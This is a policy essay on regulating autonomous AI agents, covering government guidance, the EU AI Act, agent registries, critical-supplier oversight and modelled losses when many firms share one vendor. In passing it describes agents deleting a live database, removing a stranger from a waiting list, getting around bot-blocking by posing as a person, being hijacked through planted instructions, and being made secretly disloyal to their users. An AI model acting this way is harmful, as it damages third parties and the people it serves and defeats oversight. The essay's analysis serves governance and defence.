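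The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They add that simplifying or dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it with an agent. They don't define "low-risk". Paying for paper within a $5,000 budget might qualify, but changing suppliers' bank details or reading confidential contracts probably wouldn't.

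This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which describes approvals for high-stakes actions that an agent confined to low-risk work would never take. The agencies observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so they presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work than they advise. Under the phased approach, an organisation is supposed to extend an agent's autonomy when evaluations go well, but according to the guidance, gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If so, a good test result does little to justify raising the purchasing agent's cap from $500 to $5,000.

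### Australia's and Singapore's frameworks

The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum to the Australian government's technical standard for AI is best-practice guidance for public agencies. It adds eight statements about agents and another on shutting them down. It advises agencies to define decision points and approvals for each workflow, limit how far an agent may plan, validate its tools' inputs and outputs, and monitor changes in its authorisations and behaviour. The shutdown guidance recommends kill switches, rollback to the last known safe state and secure removal of unused agents, which can otherwise be forgotten while they still have access.

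The addendum gives agents a larger role than the six agencies do. It anticipates that agents will serve large numbers of citizens, and suggests that people watch the systems run on their own and step in when needed. The six agencies want approval before any high-impact action. An Australian department could follow both by letting an agent answer routine questions under observation and requiring approval before it stops someone's benefit payment. The department would have to decide which other actions need approval and which need only observation.

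The addendum calls for transparent, auditable reasoning logs. As with the purchasing agent's records, a department should keep the logged reasoning separate from confirmed facts. It should also reconcile the logs with the addendum's call to avoid retaining unnecessary data in an agent's memory. Storing the logs separately, where the agent can't read them, would serve both aims.

Singapore's framework came first, on January 22, 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information presents it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and bound the risks beforehand, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and processes, and enable end users to act responsibly. The last part focuses more on the people who use an agent every day, such as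 the buyers who work alongside the purchasing agent.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies equally to companies that build agents and those that buy them. If a company ignored the framework and its agent harmed somebody, a claimant might cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

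### Rules for brokers and driverless cars

Industry rules can be more specific because regulators know which machine they are regulating and what can go wrong. The US market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, sets capital limits that apply whether an LLM or older software sends the order. By contrast, the US standards institute's tenets for agent identity are only advice.

The UN rules on autonomous driving of June 2026 take effect only in countries that apply them. The US road safety regulator has not finished its standards for how driverless cars should behave. Until it does, US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards that regulators wrote largely with human drivers in mind.

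Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The Act's general standard is that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under the Act, a car that asks the person inside to take over must also allow enough time for this, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if the person doesn't respond. The Act leaves the number of seconds allowed for the handover to be settled for each vehicle.

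### Where the duties fall short

The AI Act's duties depend on what an agent is for, so two agents that can do the same damage may face very different rules. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list would not be high-risk, because booking gym classes isn't an Annex III use. The same is true of a coding agent that deletes a company's live database while building ordinary business software.

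The Act's approach is reasonable because people who apply for a job or a loan can't inspect the system that assesses them or set its limits. The purchasing agent's losses fall mostly on the company that chose to use it, which can protect its own money. But agents with ordinary purposes can also harm other people, for instance by emailing an employee's personal details to a supplier. A rule about actions could cover such cases whatever the agent's purpose. For example, it could require a confirmed way to undo the action, or a person's approval, before an agent deletes, discloses or cancels something that belongs to somebody else. The Act already regulates at the level of actions when it requires two people to check biometric matches.

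The logging duties are stricter about storing records than about reading them. Article 26 requires monitoring, but it leaves the method to the provider's instructions and doesn't set how many records anyone must examine. A deployer could read ten records a month from a system like the purchasing agent, in which 1 decision in 200 is harmful, and still describe itself as monitoring. Over a year, it would have about a 45% chance of seeing even one harmful decision. The six agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis and looking first at cases where a control blocked the agent or a person refused an action, but they don't specify how often to do this.

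The requirements on stopping a system set no time limit. A stop button would not have saved Knight Capital, because its staff could already disconnect the router but had no procedure for deciding when to do it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for the worst ones, but Article 14 sets no limit on how long a system may run after someone notices a fault. California has one of the few rules that limit response time, but its 30-second limit for driverless cars covers only the time to reach a human operator.

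### The case for leaving details to standards

Regulators have reasonable grounds for not writing numerical limits into law. A 30-minute limit for stopping a system would suit the purchasing agent but be far too slow for a taxi. If the limit were one second, to suit the taxi's brakes, a hospital could be forced to cut off a system before anyone had taken over its work. Article 14 therefore requires measures that fit the risk and context, and technical standards can set figures for each kind of machine. Experts can also revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law.

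The state of the science is another reason for some caution about fixed rules. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, which suggests that lawmakers didn't consider the existing ones sufficient. The six agencies also call the relevant standards immature. A fixed rule written in 2024 might have required a control that later proved useless against prompt injection.

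The Commission reviews the Act's Annex III list every year and can add uses to it. When it does, it must consider how autonomously a system acts, among other factors. However, it can add uses only within the areas already listed. Purchasing isn't one of them, so bringing the purchasing agent into the high-risk category would normally take new legislation.

The more a law leaves its content to standards, the less it requires until those standards are finished. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in 2025, one of its reasons for delaying the high-risk duties was that the supporting standards weren't ready.

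Lawmakers could avoid much of this delay by requiring operators to choose their own figures and test them. The company would have to write down how quickly it can stop the purchasing agent after an alert, how many records it reviews each month and who may act when the manager is away. It would then run a drill every quarter and keep the results. If it had promised to stop the agent within 30 minutes and the drill took two hours, a regulator could see the failure without having set a time limit in advance. An operator could still choose an easy target, so a later standard would need to set a minimum for each industry.

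## Should autonomy be regulated as infrastructure?

Testing its own stop procedure protects a company mainly against its own agent. The company can do little about a fault in an LLM that many other companies also use, or about a stranger's agent that nobody can trace. To address these problems, some people want governments to treat autonomous AI as infrastructure, like electricity or roads. They may have any of four proposals in mind.

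- Build shared systems for identifying and limiting agents. A supplier could then look up who is behind an order from the purchasing agent.
- Place duties on the payment, identity and network services through which agents act. A bank might have to refuse payments from agents without a registered owner.
- Supervise widely used agent providers as critical suppliers. A regulator could make the purchasing agent's vendor show how it would recover from an outage.
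- Treat agent providers as utilities with duties of access and fair treatment. The vendor could not cut the company off without good reason or charge it more than a favoured rival.

Only supplier supervision has a close equivalent already in force, in finance. Regulators there have so far applied it to cloud, data and payment companies rather than to agents as such.

### Shared systems outside the agent

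*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. It compares this infrastructure with traffic safety. Driver training improves individual drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras affect everyone on the road. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would be like driver training. The paper gives agent infrastructure three functions.

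| Function | Examples in the paper | What it could mean for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Linking an agent to a legal identity, certifying its properties, giving each running copy an ID | The paper supplier can check that a real company is behind the order |
| Interaction | Separate channels for agents, ways for people to intervene, common protocols, enforceable commitments | The supplier's website has an entrance for agents with its own limits |
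| Response | Reporting incidents, undoing actions | The supplier can report a suspicious order, and the company can cancel it |

The company already has some of this internally, since a buyer can hold a payment or cancel an order. Extending it to other companies is harder. An agent ID is useless if the supplier can't read it, but an undo function helps even if only one company has it. Chan and colleagues' paper, written mainly for researchers and developers, is more a research agenda than a case for regulation, and it takes no position on what to build first.

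Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) make a more political argument in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*. Technical groups are already writing standards for connecting agents to tools, letting agents from different vendors work together, and proving delegation. Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that these separate efforts are becoming "an authority layer for the Internet", which will determine how authority passes from people to software. They want the standards to share the principle that others can verify which person or organisation authorised an agent.

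They worry that an action could be traceable while nobody answers for it. A supplier might learn which agent placed a false order, but find the company, the agent's vendor and the ordering platform blaming one another. They ask who should divide the responsibility but don't answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* also calls for records that show how authority passed between agents, and says the law needs to fill gaps in accountability.

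Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more concrete design, which came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent's principal registers it with an independent registry, which issues pseudonyms that work like number plates. A linked profile lists the models the agent uses, whom it acts for and what it may do. The supplier could ignore the ID for a $20 order of pens, confirm that one exists for a $480 order of paper, and ask to see parts of the profile before giving the company credit. If the order proved fraudulent, the registry could identify the company.

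Registering agents is harder than registering cars, because operators can copy, split or merge agents. A registry would have to record which agents each one came from, even if it exists for only 20 milliseconds.

Hadfield and colleagues think the scheme could start with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation or a new public body. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in October that it would work with industry on a framework for agents in finance, covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA has not yet turned this plan into a rule.

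### Services that can refuse an agent

A register does little good if unregistered agents can act just as easily, because an honest company would register its purchasing agent but a fraudster would not. Number plates work partly because the police stop cars without them. Banks, cloud hosts and websites would have to block unregistered agents online, which is why the proposal for shared systems tends to lead to duties on these services.

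Shruti Rajagopalan reaches a similar position from liability law. The abstract of her paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, divides agents into three groups: those that one firm builds and runs, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with nobody identifiable behind them. She tests each group against five legal doctrines, including negligence and products liability. All five fail at some point for the third group, because a court has no one to hold responsible.

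Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to make AI agents legal persons. Rajagopalan objects that bare personhood would give the court a name for the defendant but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the activity. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension.

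The benefit of registering agents depends largely on how common untraceable ones become. The purchasing agent has a known owner, as did the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the assistant that interfered with the gym's waiting list. In such cases, people can find someone to hold responsible without a register, though it took days to identify OpenAI.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests using the payment system as a checkpoint for agents. Its options include registering the wallets that agents control, setting standards for agents' access to software interfaces, and preparing powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. The post calls this "reversible unhobbling", because authorities can withdraw agents' access to tools. They can also relax the controls if fears about agents prove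 exaggerated. The central bank might hold the emergency powers while consumer regulators run the register of wallets, or a new authority could take charge.

Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* extends the idea to six "gates": legal recognition, finance, digital services, the physical world, the labour market, and scarce resources such as energy and computing power. An agent's access at each gate would depend on its verified properties. The gates also affect one another. An agent that can spend money is more dangerous if it can also earn money and use it to rent computers, so bank and cloud regulators would have to set their conditions together. Verification may be the weakest part of this design, because the six cyber security agencies doubt whether anyone can yet validate an agent reliably.

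Banks already have to check who their customers are, and payment law still applies when software sends the payment. Legal 500 reports that four British regulators said so jointly on October 30, adding that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. But this is general law applied to agents, and it does not require banks to register agents or keep a switch for cutting them off.

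Strict controls on payments could also shut agents out of the banks and push them towards cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identities or can reverse a transaction. Hadfield and colleagues, who warn of this, suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. That might restrain a well-made agent that misbehaves, but a criminal could train a model without that restriction.

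### Chan's case for limited government action

Alan Chan, who led the infrastructure paper, later argued that private companies will build most of these systems without being required to. In Chan's view, customers prefer agents they can control, so vendors have good reason to offer spending limits, previews and undo buttons. Website operators want to distinguish a customer's agent from a spam bot, so they will pay for identification. Private companies also championed HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between browsers and websites.

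Chan accepts that the incentives are imperfect. A vendor could set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button for some actions. A platform could let its own agents make more requests per minute than a rival's, or stop an agent from taking its reputation to another platform. He would have consumer agencies test for such practices, and have governments convene companies or regulate only if problems appear. Governments may lack the technical skill to build the systems themselves, and people who fear surveillance may refuse to use them.

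He makes two exceptions. If a company wants its agent to show a supplier an official ID, the government has to provide a way to verify it. The other is systemic risk, since few buyers choose an agent based on how it might affect the rest of the economy. If several businesses use the same vendor's agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could hijack all of those agents by planting one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Vendors have little commercial reason to build shared monitoring for such attacks, or emergency limits like the stock market's circuit breakers, and competition may discourage them from sharing information.

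Even here, Chan recommends monitoring first and thinks significant intervention is not yet warranted. Monitoring first works well for problems that start small, such as favouritism by a platform, because regulators can see them grow, but a fault that many firms share may cause harm without that warning.

### A thousand firms and one fault

Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent with a 1% chance of serious failure in any year. On average, 10 of these agents fail seriously each year, whether or not the failures are connected.

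If the failures are independent, the number stays close to that average, falling between 4 and 17 in about 97 years out of 100. Suppose instead that all 1,000 agents depend on one LLM, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes them all fail. Then all 1,000 firms have a failure in one year out of 100, and none do in the other 99.

A shared fault causes a higher average loss than separate faults because specialists can't help every firm at once. If every failure cost the same, the average loss would be the same in both cases. Suppose specialists can help 50 firms at a time, and a firm loses $5,000 if it gets help but $50,000 if it has to wait. If all 1,000 firms fail together, 50 of them lose a total of $250,000 and the other 950 lose $47.5 million. The total is $47.75 million, so a 1% chance of this each year gives an average loss of $477,500 a year.

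| How the faults are connected | Average failures per year | Chance that more than 50 firms fail | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm's fault is independent | 10 | Almost zero | $50,000 |
| Five vendors, 200 firms each | 10 | 4.9% | About $390,000 |
| One vendor for all 1,000 firms | 10 | 1% | $477,500 |

Splitting the firms among five vendors reduces the average loss by less than a fifth, because losing 200 firms at once already overwhelms the specialists. It also nearly rules out losing all 1,000, but that benefit disappears if the five vendors have built their agents on the same model or rent the same cloud.

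A shared vendor may also be better at security than 1,000 small firms. To match the $50,000 of the independent case, it would have to cut its chance of failure to about 0.1% a year, a tenth of the firms' own rate, which may be achievable. The example shows that a shared vendor has to be much more reliable than the separate systems it replaces, not that sharing a vendor is a mistake.

The same applies to shared safety systems. If every supplier rejects agents whose IDs it can't verify, an outage at the registry will stop all 1,000 agents at once.

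Separate agents can also fail together without sharing a fault. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in November how markets might suffer if many agents respond to similar information. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar warning from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, about trading agents that react in unison. Because each agent might be working as designed, supervising vendors for outages would miss this problem, and limits on the market itself would be more useful.

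### Supervising critical suppliers

Financial regulators have faced the problem of common failure with cloud computing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives EU regulators oversight of technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. They had designated 19 such suppliers by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

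Britain's version began in July with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that five more suppliers followed on November 17. According to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), the suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, and regulators can make and enforce rules for them. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own arrangements.

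These laws adopt the idea of supervising critical suppliers, but nobody has yet applied the British one to a company because of its agents. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the July announcement, the committee said that specific AI firms might also have to be designated as the use of AI grows.

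British financial firms depend on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. The share was 35% in 2024, though the mix of respondents changed in between. Only 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of AI they had bought, compared with 77% for AI they had built. Most firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

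Substitutes seem limited too. In the 2024 survey, the top three providers accounted for 44% of all reported model providers and 73% of cloud providers, according to Lewis Silkin (2024). Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop which found few alternatives at the level of models and computing power. (The workshop based this partly on a survey of its members' own contacts, so it is weak evidence.)

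Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. If the deployed agents stopped working, most firms would presumably work more slowly rather than lose control of their payments. This is a reason to select suppliers for regulation by how many firms depend on them, and how heavily, rather than by how autonomous their products are. A credit-scoring model that every bank uses could be more critical than a fully autonomous agent at one bank.

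Officials at the Bank of England differ over whether existing rules will be enough. In a speech quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Legal 500 reports that Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, stressed governance and compliance with current regulations in his November speech. He did not call for new ones.

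Supervision could backfire if more firms moved to the supervised supplier because they took supervision as a guarantee. In the example above, this would move firms from the second row of the table to the third. Keeping banks responsible for their own suppliers should help to prevent this. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, in light of recent outages at Microsoft and Google, the Bank also told financial institutions to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software.

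### Electricity grids and kerbs

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress then replaced voluntary reliability standards with mandatory ones, which a non-profit body develops with the industry and a federal regulator approves. Grid planners have long followed the principle that the system must keep working after losing any single major component, such as a power station or transmission line.

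Firms could apply the same test to their agents. If the purchasing agent's vendor disappeared tonight, buyers could pay tomorrow's 40 bills by hand in about two hours, so the company would pass. A bank whose agents handled thousands of payments an hour would probably fail unless it had a second system ready.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. A grid is one physical machine, so a fault in Ohio can overload lines in Ontario within minutes. Its operators can also measure voltage and frequency continuously. Agents in separate companies mostly don't affect one another so directly, unless they trade in the same market, and no comparable measurement shows that an agent is close to failing. Electricity rules therefore support a duty to plan for losing a supplier, but they are little help in writing a standard for how agents should behave.

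A different approach, proposed for roads, is to regulate the place rather than the driver. Streetsblog's *We Must Price and Manage The Curb*, an opinion piece, points out that a city may have to deal with half a dozen driverless car companies, each with different software that can change overnight. It recommends a single set of machine-readable kerb rules for all vehicles, including driverless taxis, delivery vans and private cars. Each vehicle would pay automatically for its time at the kerb, and cameras would detect illegal stops.

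This approach doesn't need a definition of autonomy, which helps because the existing scales disagree. It would suit payments well. A bank could apply the same limit to every payment from an account, whether a person or an agent sent it, much as the US market access rule treats all of a broker's orders alike.

But no public body controls websites the way a city controls its kerbs. An agent that meets a strict rule on one site can try another within a second. Rules about places also have to be simple. A "no stopping" rule would keep a taxi from stopping in a fire lane, but it could not have helped Cruise's car detect that a woman was trapped underneath it.

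### Access and loyalty

The argument for utility duties is instead that a provider may have too much power over the people who depend on it, even if its agents never malfunction.

Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises a report by Sally Hubbard on this problem. A traveller whose agent buys an airline ticket, for example, may not know whether it looked for the best price or took a cut. Hubbard recommends holding such agents to the same duty of loyalty as a human agent such as a lawyer. She also wants audits, protection against surveillance, interoperability, and rules that stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) share her concern in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They want people to have agents they control themselves, supported by open standards, market regulation, and public access to models and computing power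 that the platforms don't own.

None of the controls on the purchasing agent would catch disloyalty. Suppose its vendor secretly made it favour suppliers that paid the vendor a commission, adding $5 to the average bill. Every payment would stay under the $500 cap, but over 14,600 payments a year the company would pay an extra $73,000. That is more than the $65,000 an attacker could have stolen before the company introduced its budget.

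A duty of loyalty is separate from utility regulation. An electricity company has to supply its customers on fair terms, but it doesn't have to consider whether they use the power wisely. A lawyer owes loyalty to her clients even when they could easily hire someone else. So a duty of loyalty could apply to a small vendor in a competitive market, while a duty to serve everybody makes sense only if customers have nowhere else to go.

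In November 2025 Amazon demanded that the AI company Perplexity stop its shopping agent, Comet, from making purchases on Amazon's site. Amazon alleged that the agent got around its bot-blocking and pretended to be a person browsing, according to JOLT Digest, the online companion of a Harvard law journal. Amazon would have trouble keeping out abusive agents if it had to admit them all, but being free to refuse any agent would let it protect its own shopping tools from competition. Shared identification would narrow this dispute over access, because Amazon could no longer object that it doesn't know who is visiting.

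An article in Lawfare argues that only law can now secure a future in which people's own agents act as a counterweight to the technology companies. An address published by Brookings (2026) draws on the EU's open-internet rules, which require internet providers to treat traffic equally. The EU's Digital Markets Act is more directly relevant to agents because it can cover virtual assistants. However, it is a competition law that places some duties of access and fair treatment on a few very large companies, and it doesn't make agent providers in general into utilities.

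### Objections and replies

A government that sets standards early may lock in a bad design, such as the coarse scopes in today's standards for connecting agents to tools. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a result and leaving the method open. For instance, they could require that a principal be able to withdraw an agent's authority within a stated time. The risk is therefore a good argument against compulsory formats, but a much weaker one against compulsory results. Chan and colleagues add that some infrastructure can wait until agents have the abilities it is meant for. Waiting also has a drawback, because switching becomes expensive once products and habits depend on a particular arrangement, as Donnat notes.

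Fixed costs mainly burden small firms. If registration, audits and insurance cost $30,000 a year, that would be about 2% of the $1.46 million that the company spends through its agent. For a firm a tenth of the size, it would be about 21%. The usual answer is to set requirements in tiers. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a basic registration that gives an agent only an identifier, a standard one that brings legal protections, and a full one that requires a bond and an agreed way of settling disputes. Its incentives for registering include limited liability, which could shift losses to victims unless a bond or insurance covers them, although courts could set the limit aside in some cases. Supplier supervision avoids most of the problem because it applies to a handful of large companies. The British government expects to designate only a small number.

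The surveillance objection is harder to answer because a registry, like an identity provider, could see which services each agent uses. Hadfield and colleagues would give an agent a different pseudonym for each party it deals with, so that the bank and the paper supplier could not match their records by comparing IDs. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process if the agent had caused harm. But the bank and the supplier could still match records by amount and time if, for example, $480 left the company's account at 10:42 and reached the supplier a moment later. An attacker might also break into the registry, and a government could change the rules on who may see the data. The best protection is to collect less data, which means asking for no ID when little is at stake.

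Finally, agents may be too varied for one regime. This seems right, and it is a strong objection to licensing "autonomy" as a single activity. The more careful proposals set different requirements for different actions. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more identification before an agent opens a bank account or orders biological materials than before it buys pens. Donnat's gates allow different conditions for money, machinery and data. This flexibility makes the schemes more complex, and every extra condition adds to the fixed costs.

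### When each proposal fits

Four conditions matter most in these arguments: how much people depend on a service, whether they could replace it quickly, whether one fault could affect many users at once, and whether the harm would reach people who never agreed to the risk.

| Proposal | Conditions that justify it | Where it fits | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identification and limits | Harm to outsiders who can't tell who is responsible | Agents that make contracts with strangers | An agent that only sorts its owner's files |
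| Duties on payment and network services | Harm to outsiders, and few ways for agents to avoid the service | Large bank transfers, renting computing power | Reading public web pages |
| Supervision of critical suppliers | Heavy dependence, few substitutes, shared faults and harm to outsiders, all together | A model behind the payment systems of many banks | A vendor whose customers could switch in a day |
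| Utility duties | Heavy dependence and few substitutes, even without a fault | A dominant platform that also sells its own agents | A market with many competing vendors |

The purchasing agent meets few of these conditions. The company could do without it, replace its vendor and absorb most of its mistakes. Its dealings with outside suppliers justify little more than an ID that the suppliers can check. But if most companies in the country bought supplies through the same vendor's agents, an outage could leave thousands of small suppliers unpaid. The case for supervising that vendor would then be strong, even if the agent itself had not changed.

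Regulators therefore need to know who depends on whom, which supports Chan's recommendation to monitor. Monitoring would be more useful if regulators also stated in advance which findings would lead them to act. For example, a financial regulator could announce that it will consider designating any model provider whose failure would stop a fifth of the country's payments for more than a day. It would then have to ask every bank which models its agents run on and how long replacing them would take. Many banks may not know, since few say they deeply understand the AI they buy.
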